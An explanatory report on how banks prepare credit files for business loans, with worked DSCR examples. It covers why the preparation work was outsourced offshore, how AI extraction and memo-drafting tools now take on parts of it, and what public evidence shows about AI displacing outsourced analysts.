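# Has AI taken over outsourced financial review in lending, and who oversees the credit decision?

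## What is financial review in lending, and why was it sent offshore?

Financial review in lending means reading a borrower's accounts to work out whether the borrower can repay. Before a bank lends to a business, someone collects the firm's accounts and tax returns, enters the figures in the bank's standard template, calculates ratios, compares the results with the bank's rules and writes up the case. The documents, figures, ratings and reasons make up the credit file. A person or committee with the formal power to lend then reads the file and decides.

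Banks generally have different people prepare the credit file and make the credit decision. *General credit risk management* (2026), from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and regulators agree common standards, distinguishes the functions of bringing in business, analysing the credit and approving it. Over roughly two decades, many banks moved parts of the analysis to lower-wage countries, notably India. Generative AI (systems such as large language models, which produce text or structured data from documents and instructions) can now do some of the same steps, and an AI agent can carry out several in a row, using other software with limited human direction. The claim that AI prepares the credit file therefore needs separate evidence from the claim that it makes the credit decision.

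### One business loan from application to decision

Suppose a manufacturer asks its bank for a loan to buy machinery. The loan officer, who looks after the customer, takes the application and collects documents, typically several years of financial statements and tax returns, recent interim accounts, a list of existing debts, and a personal financial statement from anyone guaranteeing the loan. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates US national banks, counts outdated tax returns and missing documents as defects in their own right in its handbook for examiners, *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026).

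A credit analyst, often a junior one, then does the financial spreading. This means copying figures from the borrower's accounts or tax returns into the lender's standard template, so that the bank can compare borrowers with one another and across years. Tse, McCahey and Goh's *AI in Financial Spreading* calls this a bottleneck for lenders, though two of the three authors work for technology companies. The copying takes some judgement, because one company may show depreciation on its own line while another includes it in the cost of sales and gives the amount only in a note. Two analysts can easily fill in the template differently for the same borrower. At Nedbank, a South African bank, credit analysts in 86 offices used to do the spreading, and their methods varied a good deal, according to *Automation, AI, and the future of lending*, a case study by Moody's, which sold Nedbank its spreading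 software.

From the completed template the analyst calculates ratios. The central one for most business loans is the debt service coverage ratio (DSCR), which is the cash flow available to repay debt divided by the principal and interest due in the same period. The manufacturer's figures, with payments on the new loan included, look like this:

| Line in the template | Amount |
|---|---|
| Operating profit | $900,000 |
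| Depreciation, added back | $300,000 |
| Cash flow before debt payments | $1,200,000 |
| Principal and interest due in the year | $960,000 |
| DSCR ($1,200,000 ÷ $960,000) | 1.25 |
| Bank's policy minimum | 1.20 |

The analyst adds back depreciation because it is an accounting charge for wear on equipment, not a cash payment. At a DSCR of 1.25, the manufacturer has $1.25 of cash flow for every dollar it must pay its lenders. It needs $1,152,000 of cash flow to reach the 1.20 minimum, so it passes by only $48,000, or 4 percent. Lenders also define cash flow differently. Some subtract taxes, the owner's withdrawals or the cost of replacing equipment, so a reader needs to know the bank's definition to interpret its DSCR.

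A loan can meet the required ratio when it is made and miss it later, so analysts often recalculate the ratio under worse assumptions. The OCC gives the example of a hypothetical loan on a medical office building. The DSCR, which here divides the building's income after operating expenses by its loan payments, starts at 1.28. By the end of the third year it has fallen to 1.15 because a small space is empty, insurance and management cost more, and interest rates are higher. The analyst then projects the fifth year, assuming that the largest tenant may leave and rents may drop. The projected DSCR is 0.89, so the building would no longer earn enough to cover its loan payments.

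The next step is the risk rating, a grade on the bank's internal scale. Traditionally the loan officer or analyst proposes it and a separate credit risk team reviews it. Banks use the rating to decide whether to approve the loan, how to price it, how closely to watch it and how much to set aside for losses. The rating depends heavily on the spreading. In *Assistant Manager*, a job advertisement for a spreading role in Bangalore, HSBC asks applicants to understand how their work affects ratios, the customer's risk rating and, through it, the bank's risk-weighted assets. Regulators use this total to work out how much capital the bank must hold. One wrong figure in the template can therefore distort the ratio, the rating, the price of the loan and the bank's capital calculation.

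The analyst or an underwriter also checks the application against lending policy: the minimum DSCR, the maximum loan relative to the value of the collateral, the longest permitted term, and whether the owner must give a guarantee. The bank may allow a departure from these rules, called a policy exception, but it must record the exception, and the right person must approve it with reasons. The OCC tells its examiners not to criticise a loan merely because it has an exception. It is more wary of exceptions that nobody noticed, which it often traces to errors, miscalculations, system failures or breakdowns in the reviews around closing. Having no exceptions at all can also be a bad sign, because the policy may be so vague that no loan breaches it.

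All this goes into the credit memo, the written case for or against the loan, which the analyst usually drafts and the loan officer puts forward. The Basel Committee expects banks to consider and document, among other things, the loan's purpose, the source of repayment, the borrower's repayment history and current capacity to repay, the state of its industry, the proposed terms and the adequacy of any collateral or guarantee. Some of this comes straight from the template, but the analyst depends on the loan officer or outside research for information about the borrower's expertise and its position in its industry.

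Approval requires credit authority, the power of a named person or committee to approve loans up to a stated size and risk. According to the OCC, giving authority to one officer speeds up decisions and makes accountability clear, while a committee pools knowledge but can blur accountability and slow decisions. Many banks combine the two and send larger or riskier loans to higher levels of approval. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) asked US banks about their practice in 2022 for its *Small Business Lending Survey* (2024). It found that 43 percent of small banks and 58 percent of large ones let the first approver sign off on a $250,000 loan. For a $1 million loan, the shares were 12 and 32 percent. Loan size was the most common reason for adding a level of approval, followed by an insufficient DSCR, which 67 percent of banks cited. If the manufacturer's ratio had been 1.15,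 its application would probably have gone to someone more senior. When a US lender refuses credit or worsens its terms, it must send the applicant an adverse action notice that either gives the specific main reasons or explains the right to ask for them.

Review continues after approval. Before closing, loan administration staff confirm the main underwriting figures, including the DSCR, and check that the documents match the approved terms. After paying out the loan, the bank periodically collects new accounts from the borrower, tests them against the covenants (promises in the loan agreement, such as keeping the DSCR above a set level) and reviews the risk rating, commonly every year. The bank may therefore spread the same company's accounts seven or more times over a seven-year loan. This repetition gives banks a large, predictable volume of routine work, mostly on loans they have already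 made.

### Consumer loans and the score

Banks rarely examine credit card applications this way. Consumer applicants supply much the same data (income, debts, repayment history), the sums are small and the loans are similar. Lenders can therefore use a credit scoring model, a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates how likely a borrower is to default, and set fixed cut-offs for its scores. A lender might approve everyone above one score, refuse everyone below another and send the rest to its staff. Credit scoring is an established practice and already had its own appendix in the OCC's *Credit Card Lending*, an older handbook for examiners.

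The OCC's current handbook describes four results that such a system can produce: automatic approval, automatic refusal, a recommendation to approve and a recommendation to refuse. Recommendations generally go to a staff member, and a decision that departs from the model's recommendation is called an override. Most applications for unsecured loans are approved or refused automatically. Secured loans usually involve some manual review, because someone has to consider the value of the car or house. So software was making the credit decision for many card applicants long before generative AI existed, within criteria that the bank's managers had approved.

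The FDIC found that few banks automated small-business lending in 2022. Excluding credit cards, one bank in ten had a scoring system that could partly or fully automate some underwriting. Fewer than one in thirty used such a system to approve loans automatically, and fewer than one in a hundred would do so for a loan of $250,000.

The reason is partly the kind of information involved. Following academic research, the FDIC distinguishes between hard and soft information. Hard information, such as a credit score, is numerical and easy to store and send. Soft information, such as an owner's explanation of a business plan, loses much of its value away from where it was gathered. Decision-makers meet the applicant at some stage in 89 percent of small banks and 39 percent of large ones, and those meetings can make up for limited financial records, for instance at a start-up. Soft information can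 also be made hard, as when a loan officer reads a business plan and gives it a score. A bank that relies on hard information can more easily let one person collect it and another decide, whereas soft information tends to keep both tasks with the same few people.

### Why the preparation moved

Spreading closely fits this description of hard information. The analyst needs the borrower's accounts, the template and the bank's instructions, but doesn't need to visit the factory. Checking documents against a list is similar. So is writing the first draft of a credit memo, as long as the bank has a standard format and someone closer to the borrower fills in the rest.

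Banks sent this work offshore mainly because wages were lower. Analysts at Everest Group, a research firm that covers outsourcing, call this "cost arbitrage", meaning that a bank buys the same work where labour is cheaper. Investment banks made a similar move with credit research, the analysis of borrowers that they supply to bond investors. Damouni's *A passage to India* described how cost pressure was pushing that work out of the major financial centres, with the quantitative part most likely to move. In commercial banking, Bank Director's *Why Regional Banks Are Reimagining Offshoring for Growth* says banks have offshored credit reviews and other high-volume work for more than two decades. Acuity, a company that sells such services, sponsored the article and one of its employees wrote it, which is a reason to doubt the article's enthusiasm for offshoring but less of a reason to doubt its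 account of the history.

Time zones also helped. A bank in New York can send accounts to Bangalore at the end of its working day and have the completed template the next morning. Acuity Knowledge Partners' *Portfolio monitoring and underwriting support for a US-based commercial bank* describes an offshore team that delivered urgent spreads within 24 hours. Speed has commercial value to a lender. About three-quarters of the banks in the FDIC survey approved a typical small-business loan within two weeks, and banks ranked speed second only to customer service among the things their small-business borrowers care about.

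Standard templates made it possible to send the work offshore, which then made the work more standard. Acuity Knowledge Partners' *Financial spreading support to a top Canadian bank* describes a bank whose branches spread accounts inconsistently and had no written method. Acuity wrote one from the bank's credit policy, centralised the work and set up a pyramid-shaped offshore team matched to the complexity of the spreads. It reports about 15,000 spreads a year and savings of $6 million. These are the seller's own figures and have not been independently checked, but the sequence is believable, because a bank has to write down how to do a task before it can hand it to an outside provider. It can then give the same instructions to a different provider or to software.

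### Who employs the analysts, and how the bank pays

A bank that wants the work done abroad can hire an outsourcing provider, an outside firm that does the work for a fee, often with staff in lower-wage countries. Or it can open a captive centre, an offshore office that the bank owns and staffs. HSBC's spreading team in Bangalore belongs to a captive centre. Everest Group found the two models almost equally common in lending, according to its 2011 research summary, *Global Lending BPO is a US$21-23 Billion Market Only 12 Percent Tapped* ("BPO" stands for business process outsourcing). Banks favoured their own centres when they worried about risk, loss of control and complexity, and were drawn to providers by lower costs and higher productivity. Many large institutions used both. The choice also depends on a bank's size. According to Bank Director, US regional banks, those with $10 billion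 to $100 billion in assets, do not normally set up their own centres and use vendors instead.

Providers have commonly charged by the full-time equivalent (FTE), meaning the bank pays a fixed monthly or yearly rate for each analyst that covers the wage, office, supervision and profit. Some contracts set a price per completed spread instead. The pricing method determines who benefits when analysts become more productive. For example, at an invented rate of $40,000 a year, an analyst who completes 1,000 spreads costs the bank $40 per spread. If better software lets the analyst complete 2,000, the cost falls to $20. A bank with the same number of accounts to spread then needs half as many analysts, so the provider loses half its revenue from that bank. Under a price per spread, the provider keeps the gain until the bank renegotiates.

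The usual safeguard against mistakes is a two-person check, which bankers call "maker-checker". One person prepares the spread and a second, normally more senior, compares it with the source documents before it goes back to the bank. iimjobs' *Credit analysis of Annual Reviews*, an advertisement for a job in Bangalore or Hyderabad, asks for a manager to run a team of 10 to 15 people who do spreading, credit write-ups and collateral valuation. The manager must check the quality of the juniors' work and also spend half their time on their own analysis. This suggests that checking competes with other duties, though one advertisement is weak evidence of how thoroughly such teams check. The check works best on slips, such as a transposed digit or a figure in the wrong row. When the maker and the checker follow the same mistaken instruction, both will consider the result correct. A checker may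 also accept the maker's work without enough checking, which researchers call automation bias when the maker is a machine.

### How large the market is

Independent figures are scarce and old. In 2011 Everest Group valued outsourced lending work worldwide, including captive centres, at $21–23 billion, or about 12 percent of what it thought banks could outsource. Very little of this was financial review of businesses. Commercial loans made up less than 20 percent of the market, behind consumer loans and credit cards. Across all loan types, nearly 80 percent of spending went on account servicing and only about 20 percent on winning and setting up new business. If commercial loans followed the same split, which Everest did not state, new commercial lending made up less than 4 percent of the total, or under $1 billion a year. The figure for financial review could be somewhat higher, because servicing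 may include spreading for annual reviews.

Outside providers received $11–12 billion of the total. Almost 90 percent of that went to companies that run processing platforms, such as FIS, Fiserv and First Data. Only around 10 percent went to firms closer to the popular picture of outsourcing, such as Genpact and Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), although these firms were growing nearly three times as fast.

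Later sources count staff instead of money. Everest Group's *Lending Services Operations PEAK Matrix® Assessment 2024* (2024) compares 30 providers and puts the lending staff of TCS alone at 13,000 to 15,000 in 2023. That number covers mortgages, servicing and collections as well as commercial credit. A more relevant figure comes from Crisil, an Indian company that belongs to S&P Global, which advertises more than 1,000 credit analysts and over 20 years of spreading and credit assessment for banks. Neither number gives a total for financial review, and captive centres, perhaps half of the market, seldom publish their staff numbers.

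### What the lender kept

Above all, the lender kept the authority to approve credit. Bank Director lists borrower relationships, final credit approval and strategic decisions as work that stays with onshore teams. The bank also still wrote the lending policy, set the rating scale and approval limits, and answered to its regulators, who hold it to the same standard whoever does the work.

The boundary is less clear than that list suggests, because the same article also includes "credit decisioning activities" among the functions that banks increasingly transfer offshore. This probably refers to recommendations, since one task of the team in the iimjobs advertisement is "credit limit recommendation". An offshore analyst may calculate the manufacturer's DSCR, suggest a rating, propose how much to lend and draft the supporting memo, without the power to commit the bank's money.

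A recommendation can still strongly influence a busy approver. The Basel Committee has seen this in syndicated loans, where several banks lend to one borrower and some rely too heavily on the analysis of the bank that arranged the deal. It expects each bank to analyse the credit for itself. An approver who reads "DSCR 1.25, minimum 1.20" in a memo is also relying on someone else's analysis. To check the number, the approver would have to go back to the manufacturer's accounts and repeat work the bank paid someone else to do.

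## How does an AI system review a borrower's finances?

An AI system follows much the same steps as a credit analyst, from sorting the borrower's files to drafting the memo. Some products cover more of these steps than others, and a single product may combine three kinds of tool.

### Scoring models, generative AI and agents

A credit scoring model works only on numbers, such as the debt service coverage ratio, existing debts and repayment history. It can't read a set of accounts, so a person or another program has to supply the figures.

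In *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) list financial spreading, finding covenants in contracts and drafting credit memos among the uses of generative AI in commercial lending. They note that it can do all of this without serving as the scoring model.

An AI agent runs the sequence. Mao and colleagues distinguish an assistant, which mainly recommends or drafts, from an agent, which takes a series of actions towards a goal. An assistant might spread the accounts an analyst uploads, whereas an agent might find that last year's tax return is missing, request it, spread it when it arrives, run the ratios and open a case in the bank's loan software. Some designs use many agents. McKinsey's *The future is agentic* describes one group that reads reports, calculates measures and drafts text, another that checks completeness, consistency and compliance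 with policy, and a third that compiles the draft. A credit officer then has to review and edit it. McKinsey advises banks on such projects, so its description of the design is more useful than its estimates of the savings.

A buyer who hears that a product "uses AI for credit" has to ask which tool does what. An extraction tool prepares the credit file, and a scoring model with automatic cut-offs can make the decision. An agent could do either, depending on what the bank permits it to do in its systems. Errors also pass from one tool to the next, because a scoring model that receives an inflated cash flow figure will use it as if it were correct.

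### What older software could not do

Optical character recognition, a decades-old technology, turns the image of a page into text. It can convert a scanned line into "Depreciation 300,000", but that text doesn't show the year, the unit or where the figure belongs in the bank's template. Lenders also tried robotic process automation, software that repeats a clerk's clicks and keystrokes. According to Tse and colleagues, both technologies often needed as much human work as they were supposed to remove.

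Developers tried using rules about layout. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a project on credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, collected about 110 bank statements from six banks and marked by hand where the account details and transactions appear. This worked well because the formats were consistent, and the paper predicts it would work less well elsewhere. Company accounts have no such common format, since each firm and its accountant choose their own layout and wording.

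Text-matching rules have similar trouble. Nair and Shraga (2026), in *Resolving the Missing Financial Data Crisis*, wrote such rules to find four items in the annual reports of US listed companies. Their rule for cash looked for the label, searched the 50 characters before it for words like "restricted" or "beginning" that would mark a different figure, and skipped four-digit numbers that were probably years. It still scored only 5 out of 100 on a measure that counts both missed and wrong values, while the best large language model scored 83. They also tried BERT, an earlier type of language model, but it could not connect the year at the top of a column with the number underneath once software had flattened the table into plain text.

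Large language models can follow written instructions. A developer can ask for short-term debt, exclude unused credit lines, and explain that "no commercial paper outstanding" means zero. The model can then apply those instructions to a table, a sentence or a footnote, even in an unfamiliar layout. More instructions do not always help, though. When Nair and Shraga added exclusions to a small model's prompt, it began to leave out valid figures as well. A larger model did better, and the small one is now old.

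The change also began before chatbots arrived. In 2019, Moody's launched its spreading tool, which used machine learning trained on the statements of millions of borrowers.

### From documents to a draft memo

The usual sequence has eight steps, although products merge or reorder some of them.

| Step | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify documents | Uploaded files | Files labelled by type, borrower and period | Nine-month accounts labelled as a full year |
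| Read tables | PDFs and scans | Figures with their rows, columns and positions | A lost minus sign, or a figure from the wrong year |
| Map lines to the template | Extracted lines | Completed template | A correct figure in the wrong category |
| Test totals | Completed template | List of totals that disagree | False alarms over rounding |
| Compute ratios | Template and loan terms | DSCR and other ratios | Correct formula, wrong inputs |
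| Compare with policy | Ratios, application, lending policy | Passes, exceptions and gaps | A rule overlooked or misapplied |
| Draft the memo | Results of the earlier steps | Text with links to source pages | A fluent sentence that the source does not support |
| Send doubtful items to a person | Confidence scores and failed checks | Review queue | A confident error that never enters the queue |

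**Classifying documents.** The manufacturer might upload all its documents in one file, including nine months of interim accounts. If the system labels these as a full year, sales will appear to have fallen by about a quarter. The system also has to identify whose accounts they are. *FinReporting* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for company reports from the United States, Japan and China that locates the main statements and records the period they cover. That system also has to choose between consolidated figures, which include a company's subsidiaries, and separate ones. Firms in mortgage lending have begun to use AI agents, according to *MortarBench* (2026). In mortgage lending, the system may also compare applicants' claims with their bank statements.

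Newer models can work directly from the page image. The *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that converts an image into an ordered list of elements, each with its type, content and position on the page. Its developers included 5,000 blank pages in the training data to teach the model not to invent text when there was nothing to read. Tables are a more ordinary problem. *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* (2025) describes a project on the public accounts of the Indian state of Karnataka that needed a cleaning program to correct shifted columns and misplaced totals, partly because merged cells had misaligned the rows.

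A small misreading can change what a figure means. Accountants often put negative numbers in brackets, so a system that drops the brackets turns a loss into a profit. If it misses a heading that reads "in thousands", it records $900,000 as $900, which a reviewer would probably notice. If it takes depreciation from last year's column, the error is more dangerous because the result looks plausible.

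*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) separates three operations that are often grouped together as "data entry". Transcription means copying "(480,000.00)" exactly as printed. Normalisation means converting it to minus 480,000 under a fixed rule. Interpretation means deciding what the amount represents in the business, and it makes up much of the mapping of lines to the template.

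Language models have had more trouble matching figures to standard categories than copying them. *FinTagging* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on finding figures in US annual reports and matching each one to the official accounting vocabulary of more than 17,000 concepts. The models were good at finding the figures and much worse at matching them. Those models are now old, and a bank's template is far shorter than that vocabulary. But the template also contains the bank's own definitions, which a model has to take from its instructions.

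Companies complicate the mapping further when they rename, combine, split or move lines from one report to the next, as *Reclassified to Conform* (Martin, 2026) describes. If the manufacturer moves freight from overheads to the cost of sales, its gross margin falls even though the business hasn't changed. Martin's method uses the earlier years' figures that each report repeats. If a tagged line has the same figures for those years in two successive reports, the program treats it as the same line.

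**Testing totals.** Accounts contain a lot of built-in arithmetic. Panda (2026), in *FinVerBench*, catalogues the relationships a system can test:

- lines should add up to their subtotals, and assets should equal liabilities plus equity;
- profit in the income statement should match the starting figure in the cash flow statement;
- closing cash should be the same in the cash flow statement and the balance sheet;
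- this year's opening balances should match last year's closing ones.

A failed test narrows the search for an error, and in the Karnataka project it could lead the researchers to a particular page and row. Ordinary code suits this work better than a language model. When Panda gave models a checklist of such relationships, most reported errors in nearly all the error-free accounts. Even code needs some tolerance, because rounded lines may not add up exactly to a rounded total. A wider tolerance produces fewer false alarms but misses more small errors.

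**Computing ratios.** Mao and colleagues consider the strongest designs to be those in which the language model interprets the task and chooses the tool, while specialised software does the calculation. Code that divides $1,200,000 by $960,000 in debt payments returns a debt service coverage ratio (DSCR) of 1.25 every time, and an analyst can inspect the formula. The inputs are the weak point. If the $960,000 left out the payments on the new loan, the code would return a DSCR that is too high, without any warning.

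To compare a loan application with the lender's policy, an AI system can check a numerical rule, such as a minimum debt service coverage ratio (DSCR) of 1.20, with one line of code. Many lending rules are written in prose with conditions attached, and a language model can compare these with the application. The model also needs a way to leave a rule undecided. For example, *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes an Erste Bank prototype whose possible verdicts include "manual review required."

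**Drafting the memo.** The model then writes the memo from the template, the policy results and any notes from the loan officer. In a well-designed system, every figure links to its source. *Frontiers in FinTech* (2026) proposes recording each figure's document, page and coordinates. The words around a figure are harder to control. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) sorted the mistakes in AI-written memos for investors into time, unit, context and concept errors. Only 1 to 2 percent of the claims contradicted official filings, but about four in ten memos contained at least one such claim. In the manufacturer's memo, a time error might be presenting last year's profit as this year's, and a concept error might be calling operating profit cash flow.

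### A $100,000 insurance gain

Suppose a fire destroyed one of the manufacturer's machines during the year. The insurer paid $100,000 more than the machine's value in the accounts, and the company's accountant included that gain in the operating profit of $900,000. The manufacturer can't expect another such payment next year, so the analyst or AI system should subtract the gain from operating profit when judging whether the company can keep up its loan payments.

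| Line in the template | Gain treated as recurring | Gain removed |
|---|---|---|
| Operating profit as reported | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| One-off insurance gain | $0 | −$100,000 |
| Depreciation, added back | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Cash flow before debt payments | $1,200,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Principal and interest due in the year | $960,000 | $960,000 |
| DSCR | 1.25 | 1.15 |
| Against the 1.20 minimum | Passes by $48,000 | Fails by $52,000 |

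If the system leaves the gain in, it has still copied every figure from the accounts correctly, the code divides correctly and the loan passes the policy test. Checking the arithmetic won't reveal the mistake, because both columns add up. They differ only in whether a person or the system recognised the $100,000 as a one-off. That choice, made in a step that banks treat as data entry, determines whether the loan meets policy. The loan would need a policy exception, and probably a more senior approver, at 1.15 but not at 1.25.

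Removing one-off items is standard practice. FDIC examiners do it when assessing a bank's own earnings, so that unusual events don't distort their view of its core operations. Identifying the items is the hard part. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Core Earnings* (2021) calls this highly context-specific, because it depends on the firm's main business. A gain from selling a van is a one-off for the manufacturer but ordinary income for a van dealer. The right treatment of an insurance payment also depends on what it covered. If the insurer had paid for sales lost while the factory was closed, removing the payment without adding back the lost sales would understate earnings in a normal year.

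A language model can do some of this sorting with the right instructions. In a test described in *Scaling Core Earnings Measurement With Large Language Models* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), Shaffer and Wang gave GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, a definition of core earnings and a company's annual report, and asked it for the figure. The model typically adjusted for interest, depreciation and pay in shares, even though these are recurring costs. They suspected it was following a pattern common in its training data. They then had it go through the report three times, first to list unusual expenses and losses, then to list unusual income and gains, and finally to calculate the total. These results looked sound to them, and the adjusted figure predicted future profit better than reported profit did.

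Newer models may need less guidance, but a spreading tool instructed only to copy operating profit still hasn't been told to look for an insurance gain. Shaffer and Wang, who teach accounting, also warned that the faulty analyses were fluent and might seem authoritative to people who don't teach it.

A bank can add tests that check how items are classified. Software could search the notes for words such as "insurance", "settlement" and "disposal", or compare other income with previous years. If the manufacturer prepares a cash flow statement, it may also show the gain as a deduction. Each of these tests works only if someone anticipated that kind of item.

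### Confidence thresholds

A lender saves little if a person has to recheck every figure, so the system has to select which ones need checking. It usually gives each field a confidence score between 0 and 1, accepts the fields above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) treats this as an optimisation problem: accept as many fields as possible while keeping the share of errors among the accepted ones at or below a chosen limit.

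Suppose a bank tests its system on 200 fields whose correct values it already knows. At a threshold of 0.95, the system accepts 160 fields and gets 2 of them wrong, an error rate of 1.25 percent. At 0.90, it accepts 180 and gets 6 wrong, or 3.3 percent. If the bank's error limit is 2 percent, it would choose 0.95 and have people check the other 40 fields. In practice, it would need a larger test, because two errors are too few to estimate the error rate with much certainty.

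The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model how sure it is, but this works badly. Jin, Wang and colleagues at the Singaporean bank OCBC tested this on invoices and advertising order forms in *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026). The model gave a correct value a higher score than an incorrect one only 54 to 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Asking the same model for a value five times was no better, because it often returned the same wrong value each time.

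Outside evidence worked better than the models' own signals. The score based on it combines the legibility of the print, the value's position compared with similar documents, simple rules about format and arithmetic, and whether a second model returns the same answer. With an error limit of 10 percent, the system could accept 49 to 72 percent of fields using this score, compared with at most 7 percent using the models' own signals. But a 10 percent limit would be far too loose for a credit file. On real invoices, tightening it to 5 percent cut the accepted share from 49 to 28 percent.

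Kumar's *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) relies on a similar comparison. One request has the model look for each field separately, and another has it scan the whole document for whatever values it contains. A disagreement between the results helps flag a doubtful field. The extra check is worthwhile because an unnoticed error is more dangerous than a missing value, which leaves a visible gap. Lonkar adds that a bank should set separate limits for critical fields such as amounts, signs and periods, because good results on names and addresses can otherwise hide bad ones on the figures that determine the DSCR.

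An AI system can send many figures to people for review without having checked them carefully. In the system that Zhang and colleagues built, a language model can keep a figure, correct it if the filing supports the change, or send it to a person. On the same US reports, the system sent about 9 percent of fields to people when it used GPT-5.2 and all of them when it used DeepSeek-Chat, but its accuracy was the same with both.

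These scores would do little to flag the insurance gain, because they mostly measure whether the system copied the right number from the right place, and it did. The $900,000 is clearly printed in its usual position, it fits the totals, and a second model would read it the same way, so the field would get a high score and pass without being flagged. A bank could ask the model for a separate score on the classification, but there is little reason to trust that estimate either. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven models rate managers' answers in 1,946 earnings calls for qualities such as optimism and clarity. The models agreed with one another no more often when they reported high confidence. Rating a manager's tone is a looser task than classifying income, but both require interpretation.

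### Source links

A source link helps a person check a figure faster. Lonkar recommends giving the reviewer an image of the figure on the page, the exact text, the converted value, its row and column, and the results of any tests. With these side by side, the reviewer can spot a lost minus sign in seconds without opening the accounts and searching for the line.

In the memo on the manufacturer, the link beside the $900,000 operating profit leads to the income statement, which gives the same figure. The citation is correct, but the system has still wrongly classified the insurance payment as recurring income. The explanation of the fire may be in a note many pages later, and the memo doesn't link to that note because the system took no figure from it. Even a link to the right passage would not settle how to interpret it. Boustanifar and Mansouri found cases in which models cited the same feature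 of a text in support of opposite ratings. It would be more useful to require the system to link each large item of income it treats as recurring to the note that describes it, and to give a reason for treating it that way. The reviewer would then see the insurance payment, but would also have considerably more to read.

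## How much of the outsourced work has moved to AI?

AI now does some of the financial review that lenders used to buy from offshore analysts, but there is no reliable public figure for how much. The best evidence from lending comes from outsourcing providers, which describe using AI to draft credit memos and spread accounts under their own contracts, while their analysts check the results. Evidence that companies have cancelled contracts and used software instead comes mostly from customer service and general document processing. Banks are also still hiring in India and elsewhere.

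The claim that AI has taken over outsourced work can describe four different outcomes:

| Outcome | Evidence in lending | Evidence from other back-office work |
|---|---|---|
| The contract ends and software replaces it | Weak: software sellers' claims, no named lender | Moderate: anonymous savings, and reported job cuts at one bank's chat provider |
| The provider keeps the contract and uses AI | Moderate: providers' own cases, with unnamed banks | Strong: company results and contracts |
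| The work returns to the bank's own staff, who use AI | Weak: inferred from other work | Weak to moderate: anonymous interviews and consultants' arguments |
| Offshore staff remain and check what the AI produces | Moderate: providers' own cases, with unnamed banks | Moderate: providers' descriptions of their methods |

A provider that keeps its contract usually keeps some analysts as checkers, so one team can fit both descriptions. A captive centre can turn its analysts into checkers without any outside contract.

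### The MIT report behind the claim

The claim comes largely from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report from Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. Their main finding was that 95 percent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. They found that savings among the rest came mainly from spending less on outside suppliers, and much less from cutting employees.

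By their figures, companies saved $2–10 million a year by ending outsourcing contracts in customer service and document processing, and AI risk checks in financial services saved $1 million a year on outsourced risk management. These are small sums for a large bank. At the invented rate of $40,000 per analyst used earlier, $1 million pays for 25 analysts and $10 million for 250. By comparison, Tata Consultancy Services alone had at least 13,000 people working on lending in 2023.

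Neither figure measures lending review specifically. Document processing could include financial spreading, but also invoices or insurance claims, and outsourced risk management could mean checks on suppliers, customers or borrowers. Challapally and colleagues relied on executives' own reports, kept the companies anonymous and did not say how many had made each saving.

There were probably very few successful cases. The report found that only 5 percent of organisations had put a custom or task-specific AI tool into production, which would be two or three of the 52 interviewed if the same share applied to them. It describes its adoption figures as only directionally accurate and says that companies willing to talk may differ from those that refused. Other improvements made at the same time may have contributed to the savings. Returns were measured six months after a pilot, which is short compared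 with outsourcing contracts that can run for six or seven years. Project NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents, so it has an interest in the report's advice to buy such systems.

Challapally and colleagues write that the savings came without material workforce reduction, but also that AI displaced 5 to 20 percent of customer support and administrative processing work at the companies concerned. Both can be true if many of the people who lost work were employed by suppliers, because a bank that cancels a contract for offshore analysts doesn't reduce its own workforce.

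Sellers of lending software have since used the finding in their advertising. On its sales page *LOAN UNDERWRITING → AI*, Kolena tells lenders that AI is "predominantly replacing outsourced, offshore workers". Among other figures, it cites a forecast that the market for document outsourcing, which it calls the spending that AI displaces, will grow from $9.1 billion in 2026 to $15.1 billion in 2036. Forecast growth of two-thirds does little to support the claim that AI is replacing the service.

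### What the providers' results show

The latest results from companies that serve banks show revenue growth. If AI had already replaced a large part of outsourced work, some providers should be losing revenue. The figures below come from Genpact (2026), EXL (2026), Hexaware (2026) and two New Indian Express articles, *Capgemini Q3 revenue rises 11.7% as AI demand drives second upgrade* (2026) and *Cognizant Q3 revenue rises 4.6% as financial services, technology businesses grow* (2026).

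| Company and quarter | Total revenue, change on a year earlier | Part of the business closest to banking operations |
|---|---|---|
| Genpact, third quarter 2026 | +7.3% | Core Business Services: flat |
| EXL, second quarter 2026 | +15.6% | Banking, capital markets and diversified industries: +10.6% |
| Capgemini, third quarter 2026 | +11.7%, excluding currency effects | Financial services clients: +17% |
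| Cognizant, third quarter 2026 | +4.6% | Financial services clients: +12% |
| Hexaware, third quarter 2026 | +4.3% | Banking clients: +13.5% |

These categories are much broader than credit review. Cognizant and Hexaware mainly sell technology services, and EXL's banking category includes companies in other industries. A provider could lose half its spreading work without visibly changing these totals.

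The results of Genpact, an older outsourcing company, are the clearest sign of a shift. Its traditional business, Core Business Services, still makes up 71 percent of revenue, but its revenue was flat from a year earlier at $980 million. Nearly all the growth came from Advanced Technology Solutions, which sells AI, data, technology and advisory services and whose revenue grew 30.3 percent to $405 million.

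Some of that growth is existing work under a new type of contract. In Benzinga's *Genpact Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Balkrishan Kalra described "rotating" existing clients to operations run by AI agents. He expected Genpact to sign well over $1 billion of contracts for its agents in 2026, more than five times the 2025 total. He said over half of the agent contracts to date had come from new clients. Genpact was also giving up some work that did not fit this strategy. A flat traditional business could therefore reflect clients moving to Genpact's own AI, clients leaving, or Genpact dropping them.

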